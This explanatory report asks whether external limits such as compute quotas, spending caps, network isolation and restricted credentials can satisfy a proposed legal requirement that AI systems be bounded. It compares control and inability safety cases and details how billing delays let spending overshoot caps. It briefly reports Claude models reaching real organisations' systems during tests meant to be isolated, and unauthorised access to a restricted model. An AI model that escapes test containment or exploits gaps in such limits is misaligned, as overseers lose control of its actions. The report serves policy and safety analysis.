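# Whether externally enforced limits can satisfy a legal requirement that an AI system be bounded

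## What a bounded-operation requirement asks for

A bounded-operation requirement is a legal duty to state the limits of an AI system's operation in advance and to show that the system stays within them. Older branches of engineering have long worked this way. The designers of a bridge calculate how much weight it can carry before anyone builds it, and an authority can check their figures. Developers of large AI models have no comparable figures. They train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. Under a bounded-operation requirement, they would have to show that a system stays within its stated limits before anyone was permitted to build or use it.

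Whether external limits can satisfy the requirement depends largely on what counts as demonstrating that a system is bounded. An operator can restrict a model with computing quotas, spending caps, blocks on network traffic, and logins that give access to only some files. These limits are external because infrastructure around the model enforces them. An intrinsic bound is a limit on what the model itself is able or disposed to do. ControlAI, the non-profit organisation that drafted the requirement, left open whether a firm's proof that its external limits hold, without any evidence about the model, would show that the system is bounded.

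### Origin in "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, by which it means AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. In October 2024 it published a plan called "A Narrow Path", whose first phase aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. That phase relies on four safety conditions, which the blog note *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists as no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and no AIs that reach superhuman level at general tasks. The note calls the first condition extreme and the condition against unbounded AIs reasonable, but does not discuss what "unbounded" means.

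Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the term that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). Miotti's model is high-risk engineering, in which the people who build a plane or nuclear plant work out beforehand how it might fail and what its safety margins are. AI developers cannot say what a model will be able to do before its training run ends, and they may still be discovering new capabilities a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to state, before deployment, that a system can do one thing and cannot do another under given conditions.

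The examples in the Future of Life Institute interview mix the two kinds of limit, those in the model and those in its surroundings. One example is an image-recognition network that looks for cancer in scans. Miotti is fairly confident that it will not hack other systems, because its developer trained it only on pictures of cancer and it can only output text. Those limits are in the model. Miotti adds that the developer gives the network no access to anything that can execute code, which is a limit in its surroundings. Miotti also mixes the two in describing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as bounded to its domain, especially if nobody connects it to other tools.

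General-purpose models are harder to bound. Miotti believes that developers could do it in principle, though perhaps not for full superintelligence, and limits the requirement to "capabilities of concern," meaning those that a jurisdiction considers dangerous or has made illegal, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. A developer might meet the requirement with an interpretability technique, which is a method for reading what goes on inside a model, or by guaranteeing that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked the subject out from other material. Both of these suggested proofs concern the model, but Miotti would leave the choice of method to developers and says that regulators need not be prescriptive. A firm that wanted to rely on its network settings could fairly cite that remark.

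### ControlAI's wording

Two ControlAI documents phrase the condition as a regulatory rule. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief, contains a prohibition headed "No Unbounded AIs". It states that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system that lacks a safety case, which it describes as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the US government on 14 March 2025, states that nobody should develop or deploy a system "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". The stated purpose in both documents is to keep AI systems predictable and controllable.

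A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough within a stated scope. The term comes from other industries, and *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six industries in the UK use the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An applicant can include external limits in the scope by stating that the case holds only while the system runs under a certain spending cap and reaches only certain machines.

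*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways to support a claim that a system's capabilities are limited. A control argument is that the system could cause serious harm, but design or configuration controls prevent it. An intrinsic argument is that the limit lies in the model itself, either because the model cannot cause the harm however anyone modifies or uses it, or because its training makes it refuse. A law that required only a safety case would therefore allow either argument.

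ControlAI's phrasing narrows the choice only a little, and it gives some support to both readings. The brief refers to why the AI "won't use" a capability, which is a weaker requirement than that the AI lack it. A model that never gets the opportunity won't use the capability. But "won't" can also describe the model's own disposition, and on that reading external limits are irrelevant. The 2025 version omits this wording, and "regarding" could cover nearly any argument. The phrase "developed or deployed" counts against the firm that relies on network settings, because during development there may be no deployer yet, and so no cap or list of permitted machines for the eventual use. A safety case at that stage would have to rest on the model, or on promises about every later use of it.

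Under a separate heading, "No Environmental Breakout", ControlAI says that AI systems must not escape their designated environments. The regulator could also bar them from reaching outside machines and networks, "even with authorisation", if it judged the amount or breadth of access unsafe by design. Unusually, permission from the firm that runs the system would be no defence, so a regulator could accept a firm's safety case and still remove a connection from its list of approved ones. Miotti argued in the Future of Life Institute interview that an AI able to leave its environment nullifies every other safeguard, much as a jail cell is useless if the prisoner can open it. The company would carry the burden of proof.

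Both sides can find support in this second prohibition. A firm might argue that ControlAI clearly expects AI systems to run inside environments designed for safety, since its 2025 comments refer to "security measures placed upon them". An opponent might answer that the environment already has its own rule, so a separate rule against unbounded AIs would add little if the environment alone could satisfy it. The opponent's argument would be stronger if these were statutes, but they are short policy papers that were not written to be read this closely.

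### The three licences

The prohibitions sit inside a licensing scheme with three tiers, which the two documents describe in nearly the same terms.

- **Training licence.** A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.
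- **Compute licence.** Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need one. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- **Application licence.** Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need one. In the 2025 version the applicant also declares the purpose and the sector of use. The licence covers modifications to approved models, and approval is automatic where a new application closely resembles a licensed one and brings no significant upgrade in capability.

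A business that wants to use an existing model would fall under the scheme's third tier. Neither document explains whether adding a new tool or a login with broader access counts as an upgrade in capability, although either can greatly change what the business's system can do. The prohibitions apply more widely than the licences. In the ControlAI brief, they cover even models below the thresholds, including under the rule against unbounded AIs. A regulator could respond to a breach by withdrawing licences, deleting the system or seeking criminal prosecution.

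### Legal status in December 2026

There is no known statute, and no known pending bill, that imposes a bounded-operation requirement. It remains a proposal. Several measures come near it.

In the United States, the nearest proposal to a bounded-operation requirement is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it would ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until that department had issued safety rules. Firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. This approval process is the right procedure for a bounded-operation requirement, and the department could write one into its rules, but the reported provisions do not require firms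 to show that a system's operation is bounded. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

An earlier California bill, from 2024, came closer in substance but did not become law. *Safety Cases* quotes its requirement for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities", and criticises the language as nebulous.

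In Britain, ControlAI has drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. It would also require ministers to prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous skills during training. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, was due to propose the bill the next day without government backing. Sobel has since introduced it, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Earlier in the year, a speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) page, listed licensing and safety demonstrations before deployment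 among the aims of ControlAI's UK campaign. The bill's prohibitions and restrictions include neither.

One clause of the bill does bear on external limits. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless would consider any extra precautions the developer took, except to the extent that they were meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than prevent its development. Building such a system inside a very secure container would therefore not count in the developer's favor. Here ControlAI comes close to ruling out external limits, but only for superintelligence, not for ordinary business software.

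Other laws and proposals impose different kinds of duties. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the duty under European Union law to report serious incidents, which applies once something has gone wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts a California Senate bill among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control over AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal on emergency shutdown, but a power to stop a system does not oblige anyone to show beforehand what the system can do.

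### An invented example, and the terms it illustrates

The following case is invented. A firm receives invoices from its suppliers and wants an AI agent to handle them, an agent being a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. Another company trained the model, which is a general-purpose one. The firm asks for permission to run the agent under a bounded-operation requirement with ControlAI's wording, and it declares these limits:

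- a cap of $400 a day on model usage, which is what the firm pays to run the model and has nothing to do with what it pays its suppliers;
- a quota of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes;
- network access to three hosts, or named machines, and to no others;
- one credential, which lets the agent read invoices and prepare payments of up to $5,000 each.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
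|---|---|---|
| Model artifact | The trained model as a file of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), apart from any particular use | The same file could run in a hospital or a bank |
| Deployment | One model running in one environment with its tools, data connections, credentials and limits | The invoice agent with its cap, quota, three hosts and credential |
| Developer | Whoever trains the model or places it on the market | The company that trained the model |
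| Deployer | Whoever runs the model for a purpose and can change its surroundings | The firm, which could raise the cap to $800 tomorrow |
| External limit | A restriction that infrastructure around the model enforces | The network block that stops traffic to a fourth host |
| Intrinsic bound | A limit in the model itself, which goes wherever the model goes | An inability to write working attack code, if the model had one |

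Under ControlAI's application licence, the invoice firm would count as a "developer" because it builds an application. In the terms used above, it is a deployer. The difference matters because the firm controls the login and the network but did not train the model.

A system can have both intrinsic and external limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes making an AI agent safer by training it on a limited dataset for one task and then limiting the actions open to it. The training produces an intrinsic bound, and the restriction on actions can be an external limit. The invoice firm's four declared limits are all external, so a copy of the model artifact on another machine would have none of them.

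An examiner (the regulator's official or an assessor acting for the regulator) would find that the application is precise on some points but omits details on others. The firm has capped each payment at $5,000 but has declared no limit on the number of payments or their total. It has not stated who releases a payment once the agent has prepared it. The application also contains no evidence on whether the model could write an exploit for one of the three hosts or alter the bank details on a genuine invoice. The examiner would also need to know which capabilities are "of concern". ControlAI would leave that list to an AI Safety Board within the regulator, and until the board had drawn it up, the firm could not be sure what its safety case had to cover.

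## Deciding whether the deployment or the model must be bounded

The invoice firm's application describes an agent running in one environment, behind one set of limits. The examiner must first decide whether the firm has to bound that deployment or the underlying model. The firm can support the claim "This deployment cannot send data to a fourth host" with its firewall settings and a record of blocked test traffic, because the claim is about a single environment. Firewall settings are no evidence for "This model cannot write an exploit", which is a claim about every environment in which someone could realistically run the model, including ones with better tools and no limits. To support that claim, the firm would need tests of the model or knowledge of how its developer built it.

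If the model can't cause a certain harm in any realistic environment, it can't cause it in the firm's environment either. Proof of the model claim therefore also proves the deployment claim, but not vice versa.

Whether the examiner needs proof that the deployment is bounded or that the model is bounded depends mostly on the harm. Some harms require something that only this deployment has. A copy of the model on a stranger's server cannot pay a false invoice from the firm's account because it lacks the firm's credential, so a bound on the deployment is enough for that harm. But any copy of the model could write attack code, because that requires nothing from the firm. The same is true of most of ControlAI's "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The firm's four limits mostly protect its own money and systems, so its proof may be correct but not address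 the harms the rule is about.

### One model in two products

Two products that the AI company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 show how much a claim that a deployment is bounded can differ from a claim that its model is. Both products use the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as open to general use and Mythos 5 as reserved for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned Fable's safeguards cautiously, so they catch some harmless requests, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos.

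Suppose Anthropic told an examiner that Fable 5 will not write exploits. This might be true of the Fable deployment, and testers could check it by sending thousands of requests and counting how many got past the safeguards. It would be false of the underlying model, because Mythos 5 is the same model and Anthropic says it has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next versions, with one underlying model offered as two products and Mythos open to organisations that apply for it.

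Deployments can differ even more when people hold the weights themselves. A company could run a downloaded model on a computer with no network connection while a hobbyist gives the same model access to a web browser and a credit card.

### Inability arguments and control arguments

*Safety Cases* sorts the safety arguments a developer might make into four kinds, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The fourth kind, deference, relies on the word of the head of the security service, much as a developer might rely on a credible AI adviser to vouch for another AI system. An inability argument fits a claim that the model is bounded, and a control argument fits a claim that the deployment is bounded.

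To make an inability argument, a developer first has a red team, testers who act as attackers, list the ways in which users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restricted them, for instance if the weights were public. Testing those strategies directly would often be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out the strategies, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of the tasks to draw out abilities it might not otherwise show. If the model still fails, the developer has to defend three assumptions: that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, that the model will not acquire it later, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. The argument is demanding, but it applies to any copy of the model because it doesn't rely on restrictions.

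A control argument has much the same structure, except that the red team works inside the restrictions. It assumes that some users and some models will try their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and is meant to show that they cannot get past the controls. *Safety Cases* lists two prerequisites: the controls must actually restrict the system, and the weights must be secure. The second is easy to overlook in an application that focuses on network restrictions, but those restrictions do not apply to a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

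*Safety Cases* combines the two kinds in a short argument that AI systems are likely to be safe if they cannot replicate autonomously, or if their weights are secured and someone monitors their actions on the server well enough. An examiner can accept either condition, but an applicant relying on the second must prove both that the weights are secure and that the monitoring is adequate. The invoice firm could not do this alone, because the model's developer holds the weights and would have to supply the evidence about their security.

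Trained refusals are intrinsic bounds because they lie in the model's disposition. But like the robber who does not steal, the model still has the ability, and someone who holds the weights may be able to train the refusal away. An examiner who reads "the model will not do this" should find out whether the applicant means that the model cannot do it.

A law that strictly required inability would exclude many of the models that firms most want to use, and the people drafting it would have to want that result. *Safety Cases* rates tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but rates them weak on scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of those dangerous capabilities.

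### The scope of a safety case

A safety case holds only for the conditions stated in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches possible conditions for a large general-purpose model. Anyone with a free account can reach the model through an API (the interface other software uses to send it requests), and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through several steps), and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

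Every item on that list is a premise. If the developer dropped the monitoring or posted the weights online, the system might still be safe, but the applicant would no longer have shown that it is. *Safety Cases* adds a time limit, which it calls the deployment window. To run the system for longer, an operator would need a reassessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates.

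An inability argument also has a scope. It might cover any environment and any tools now available for two years, but exclude a buyer who retrains the model at great expense. The invoice firm's scope would be much narrower, covering one version of the model under the four declared limits until the approval expires.

### Events that separate a model from its limits

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because anyone can then run them with any tools and nobody can recall the copies. Claims about the developer's own hosted service remain true, but they do not cover what other people do with the weights. An inability argument still holds, because it already assumes unrestricted use, but it needs a wider margin of safety. *Safety Cases* points out that people can train an open model on data that brings out new capabilities. A developer who had planned to watch for this and withdraw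 the model can no longer do so.

Theft has the same effect on the stolen copy, with less warning. The invoice agent would still run behind its network block, and the firm's claims about what that agent can reach would still be true. The inability argument would also still hold. But any argument that external limits keep the model from helping to build a weapon would fail, because it depends on the weights being secure. An examiner who accepts external limits against a portable harm should ask for evidence about the custody of the weights as well as about the limits.

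Re-hosting usually involves no wrongdoing. A cloud company may run the model under licence on its own machines, or a deployer may move to a cheaper provider. Evidence about the model still applies, provided the new host runs the same unaltered file. But the new host may filter nothing and keep no logs, so evidence about the old environment no longer applies.

When a customer resells access by giving a stranger its login, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the stranger uses the model there. The resale doesn't affect the model claim, the limits that the developer enforces on those servers, or its power to close the account. The claim about who can use the model fails, along with any limit that existed only in the customer's own systems. If an employee of the invoice firm sold its login to the model, the $400 daily cap on model usage would probably still apply because it is attached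 to the account, but the three-host rule would not because it exists only in the firm's network.

Before release, a developer may be unable to claim that either the deployment or the model is bounded. It runs the model in training, tests and its own research before there is a deployer and before capability tests are complete. *Safety Cases* treats internal deployment as a decision that needs its own safety case, and gives as examples using a model to automate AI research and testing it somewhere less secure than before. Tests can do damage outside the laboratory. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic meant to isolate. Limits planned for the eventual product would not have applied to those tests. An examiner should therefore treat the developer's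 test environment as a deployment.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic bounded an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mainly by restricting who could use it. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic said it had withheld the model from general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group of roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements first.

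Anthropic could not argue that Claude Mythos was unable to hack, so it had to rely on controlling who could use the model. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), the model performed at or near the upper limit of nearly all existing tests of cyber capability.

That control failed on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online chat group reached the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg). They combined the access of one member, who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, with a guess at the model's location based on leaked information about the company's practices. The group used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared about two weeks later. Cal-CSIC wrote on 28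 April that Anthropic had since revoked the access. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence of any effect beyond the supplier's environment.

In the terms used above, this was closer to a resale of access than to a theft of weights. A claim that only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview would have been false from the first day. Anthropic could still cut off any user, but that was of little use until somebody noticed the intruders. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If Lindner is right, this kind of bound weakens with each partner that joins, even if every partner is careful.

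Central control had the advantage of letting Anthropic cut off some users while others kept access, which published weights would have ruled out. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the company disabled a more widely released version, and that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview.

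The speed of events that month should also make an examiner cautious. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient. Both judgments may have been accurate at the time, but a safety case for Fable would have relied on very new software, and an examiner would have needed both a description of the safeguards and their test results.

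### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

A legislator can regulate both the model and the deployment. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. According to its recitals, a model is not a system on its own and becomes part of one when someone adds components such as a user interface.

The duties on models fall on the provider, which is usually the company that trained the model. It must keep technical documentation and inform the businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls into this category, the same figure as in ControlAI's training licence. Providers of these models must run tests, including adversarial ones, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the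 model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The last duty concerns custody of the weights, which a control argument depends on.

The duties that apply to a system depend mainly on how it is used. A system for screening job applicants can count as high-risk, while the same model in a spelling checker would not. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and deployers have to follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. An invoice agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the Act, most evidence about the agent's dangerous capabilities would therefore come from the model's developer, and very little from the firm.

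The Act does not require anyone to prove that a model or system is bounded, so it is a precedent only for the division of duties. That division is not strict either, because a provider can meet its duty to reduce a model's systemic risks partly through filters and access rules, which are external limits. The Act's definition of general-purpose models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. ControlAI's wording, "developed or deployed", would cover that period.

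### Testing the "Bounded AI" proposal

*Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), by Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, is the most direct attempt to define a bounded system. It proposes building AI whose large effects stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints inside it. It calls an AI unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. To judge a system, one assesses how far its effects could go and whether people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system is bounded if these four answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage.

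The invented invoice agent makes a fair test:

| | How far could the effects go? | Could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside invoice handling** | Up to $5,000 a payment under the credential (the $400 daily cap covers only the cost of running the model), with no declared limit on the number or total of payments | Unknown, because the firm has not said who releases payments |
| **Outside invoice handling** | Three hosts, unless the model can break into one and go further | The firm could revoke the credential or cut the connection, if it noticed in time |

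The application fails as it stands. The firm could fix the first row by capping the daily total and having an employee release each payment, without changing the model. The second row is harder to fix because it depends on what the model could do to the hosts.

Mateusz usefully answers that difficulty by arguing that the effects that matter are those of the "joint system", meaning the model together with its tools and safeguards. The model's surroundings can widen its capabilities as well as narrow them, so external limits count. But they work only if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. The firm has to show that the model could not defeat these particular limits, not that it could never write an exploit anywhere. This claim is much narrower, but it is still about the model. *Safety Cases* builds the same condition into its control arguments.

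The proposal is less convincing about how developers would obtain suitably weak models. One example is an agent that can write software but cannot deliberately introduce vulnerabilities. These look like the same skill put to different uses. Mateusz recognises the general problem and calls a domain "high-risk" when the capabilities that bring its benefits are hard to separate from those that cause damage. Some of the essay's optimism rests on how uneven models were in early 2025, when one could answer PhD-level questions and still play noughts and crosses badly. That evidence is now dated, since by November 2026 Anthropic had reported that its latest model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black-hole physics. Developers can still build narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor,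 but they can no longer count on a general-purpose model being narrow without being designed that way.

The other weakness concerns copies of the model. Several of the essay's examples forbid an AI from having the ability to copy itself out of its environment, but a person could steal the model even if the AI lacked that ability. The four questions concern one system in one setting, so they are a good test of a deployment but a poor test of a model artifact, since a stolen or published model would need new answers everywhere somebody ran it.

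### The object to be bounded in each situation

| Situation | Object to be bounded | What the applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the deployer's own credential or data, as a false payment does | The deployment | The limits hold, and the model cannot defeat them |
| Any copy could cause the harm, and the developer keeps the weights | The deployment, together with the custody of the weights | The limits hold against the model and its users, and the weights are secure |
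| Any copy could cause the harm, and nobody can show that the weights are secure | The model | The model cannot cause the harm even without restrictions |
| The developer publishes the weights | The model | The same, with a margin for later training and better tools |
| Another company hosts the same weights | Each host's deployment | The new host's limits hold; earlier evidence about the model still applies if the file is unchanged |
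| Customers could lend or sell their access | The deployment, including its user accounts | The limits on the developer's servers hold for any user, and the developer can detect and cut off intruders |
| One model serves both a public and a restricted product | Each deployment separately | The public product's safeguards work, and only approved users can reach the restricted one |
| The developer uses the model before release | The developer's internal deployment | The test environment contains the model even if its abilities turn out greater than expected |

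## Listing the external limits and what each one restricts

The invoice firm has declared four kinds of limit: a compute quota, a spending cap, network isolation and a restricted credential. Different software enforces each one, and the examiner needs to know which. An instruction telling the agent to spend no more than $400 is not an external limit, because the model could misread or ignore it. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They advise against relying on an agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. Unless the equipment's own control software enforces those boundaries, they want developers to build the checks into the agent's tools. The tools should accept only approved classes of command, at a limited rate,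 and let a human operator override the agent at once.

### Compute quotas

A compute quota restricts how much work a model does in a given time. The model's provider usually enforces it on its own servers, often with a method called the token bucket. The tokens in the bucket are permits, not the text tokens that a model processes. The method has four steps:

1. The account starts with a full bucket of *B* permits.
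2. Each request uses up permits: one if the quota counts requests, or one for each text token if it counts those.
3. The provider refuses any request that the remaining permits do not cover.
4. The bucket refills at a steady rate of *r* permits a minute until it is full.

In any period of *t* minutes, the account can therefore use at most *B* + *rt* permits. With a quota of 60 requests a minute and a bucket that holds 60 permits, an agent that has been idle could make 120 requests in the next minute. If the bucket holds one permit, the most it could make is 61. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for the company's API and warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one a second. If an applicant states the rate but not the bucket size, the largest possible burst is unknown.

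The examiner also needs to know what the quota counts. Anthropic's default input limits count only text that the provider has not already stored in a cache. In the company's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of the input comes from the cache. An invoice agent that processes the same payment rules with every invoice would also benefit from caching, so its declared quota could be accurate and still be only a fifth of the input the model processed.

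A concurrency limit restricts how many jobs run at once. The provider adds one to a counter when a job starts, subtracts one when it ends, and delays or refuses new jobs while the counter is at its maximum. This does little to restrict the total number of jobs over time. A limit of ten still allows 20 jobs a minute, or 28,800 a day, if each job takes 30 seconds, and more if jobs are shorter. Anthropic sets a similar limit on batch requests, which it processes in the background. A customer on the lowest of its standard tiers can have 200,000 in the queue.

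Quotas also differ in whose usage they add together. If a limit of 50 requests a minute applies to each running copy of the agent, a firm that starts 20 copies can make 1,000 requests a minute. Anthropic avoids this by applying its limits to the whole organisation, and customers can set lower ones for individual subdivisions of an account, called workspaces. But it has separate limits for batch requests, a faster mode and most of its models. On that same lowest tier, an organisation can generate 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2 and another 400,000 with Claude Opus 5.5. The invoice firm would have to declare which models and services its agent may call, or the examiner would have to add up the limits for all of them.

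Once those details are settled, a quota supports a claim such as "this account cannot generate more than about 6 million output tokens an hour". As evidence, the firm could provide a load test in which the provider refused the excess requests, and a record of its account's limits, which Anthropic lets customers retrieve programmatically. Neither would show the examiner what the agent did with its tokens. Quotas and caps do not limit how severe a harm can be, because a message that changes a supplier's bank details can be as short as a harmless one.

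### Spending caps

The firm's $400 a day covers only the cost of running the model, so it hardly restricts how much money the agent can move. If the agent uses 20 cents' worth of model time to prepare one payment, $400 covers 2,000 payments. At the credential's maximum of $5,000 each, those would total $10 million.

#### Caps on model usage

To enforce a cap on model usage, a provider records each request, works out its price and adds that to a running total, which it compares with the cap. If the total has reached the cap, the provider refuses further requests or only sends an alert, depending on the product. These steps take time, and the agent can keep working in the meantime.

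When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap for its tier, which is $500 on the lowest standard tier, the API rejects its requests until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. Customers can also set lower caps. A cap on an account's default workspace may not count usage from the company's web console or from agents that Anthropic hosts, so a firm that runs a hosted agent in that workspace should rely on the organisation-wide cap, which counts both.

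According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers can choose an alert, which lets requests continue, or a hard limit, which makes the API refuse them. A customer who enters a monthly limit must also turn on enforcement. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed the limit.

The effect of OpenAI's caps seems to have changed more than once. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI*, a blog note from May 2024, quoted a settings page on which the company promised to reject requests once a project passed its cap. A customer later reported on the company's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that support staff had confirmed that these limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. An examiner should therefore ask for a dated copy of the provider's terms and a recent test,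 since a screenshot of the configured amount would have looked much the same throughout.

Google's *Billing* guide for its Gemini models warns that billing data can arrive about 10 minutes late, and that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past a project's cap. A prepaid balance can also fall below zero. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states that the customer pays for any excess during the delay.

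Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a separate control, a spending cap that covers one service in one project. After the cap takes effect, requests already in progress run to completion, and storage and running machines continue to cost money. If an administrator then lifts the cap, it will not take effect again that month unless someone increases the amount, so an examiner should ask who can lift it.

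Other cloud budgets only send alerts by default. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets for Azure, its cloud service, states that exceeding a budget does not stop usage. Cost data typically arrives after 8 to 24 hours, and Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours. About a year ago, Microsoft wrote that its Azure OpenAI service had no hard spending limit and that customers would have to build their own shut-off. Microsoft has published instructions for one, in which a budget alert starts a script that disables login by API key. The script runs only after the delayed alert arrives, and an agent that signs in by another method might keep running.

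AWS, Amazon's cloud division, typically updates its budget data every 8 to 12 hours. Customers can attach an action to a budget alert, such as a policy that stops an account from creating new resources, but this would not necessarily stop an agent that was already running. In its best-practice guidance, AWS promises only that billing data will refresh at least once a day, so a cautious examiner would assume a delay of 24 hours.

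Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their hard caps as monthly, but the invoice firm has declared a daily cap. A monthly cap of $12,000 averages $400 a day, but the agent could spend all of it on the first day. The firm would need either a provider with a daily cap or its own gateway, a program that every request to the model must pass through and that keeps a daily count. Like the three-host rule, a cap in that gateway would not restrict anyone who bought the firm's login.

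#### How far spending can overshoot a cap

The overshoot depends on how fast the agent spends and how late the billing data arrives. Suppose the agent spends $100 an hour. It reaches its $400 cap after four hours, but with a six-hour delay the system that enforces the cap does not register this until the tenth hour. By then the agent has spent $1,000. In general:

final spending = cap + (hourly spending × delay in hours) + cost of work already in progress

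Leaving out work in progress, the same agent with the same daily cap would reach these totals:

| Delay before usage stops | Spending that day |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About $417 |
| 6 hours | $1,000 |
| 12 hours | $1,600 |
| 20 hours or more | $2,400, the same as with no cap |

A firm could allow for the delay by setting the cap below its true limit, and Google Cloud recommends setting it slightly below. To be sure of stopping at $400 with a six-hour delay, the firm would have to subtract six hours of spending from $400. At $100 an hour, that spending is $600, so no cap would work. If the firm slowed the agent to $40 an hour, it could set the cap at $160 and stop at $400.

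This calculation should use the agent's highest possible spending rate, not its average, and the compute quota helps to establish that rate. A quota of 100,000 output tokens a minute allows 6 million an hour, which would cost $120 an hour for output alone at an assumed price of $20 per million. The firm can defend its spending cap only if it also has a quota or another reliable limit on how fast the agent spends.

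#### Caps on money the agent can move

The firm's bank or payment service has to enforce a cap on payments, because no money passes through the model's provider. A limit of $5,000 per payment is simple to enforce, since the service can check each request separately. A daily limit is harder, because the service must also track how much the agent has already spent that day.

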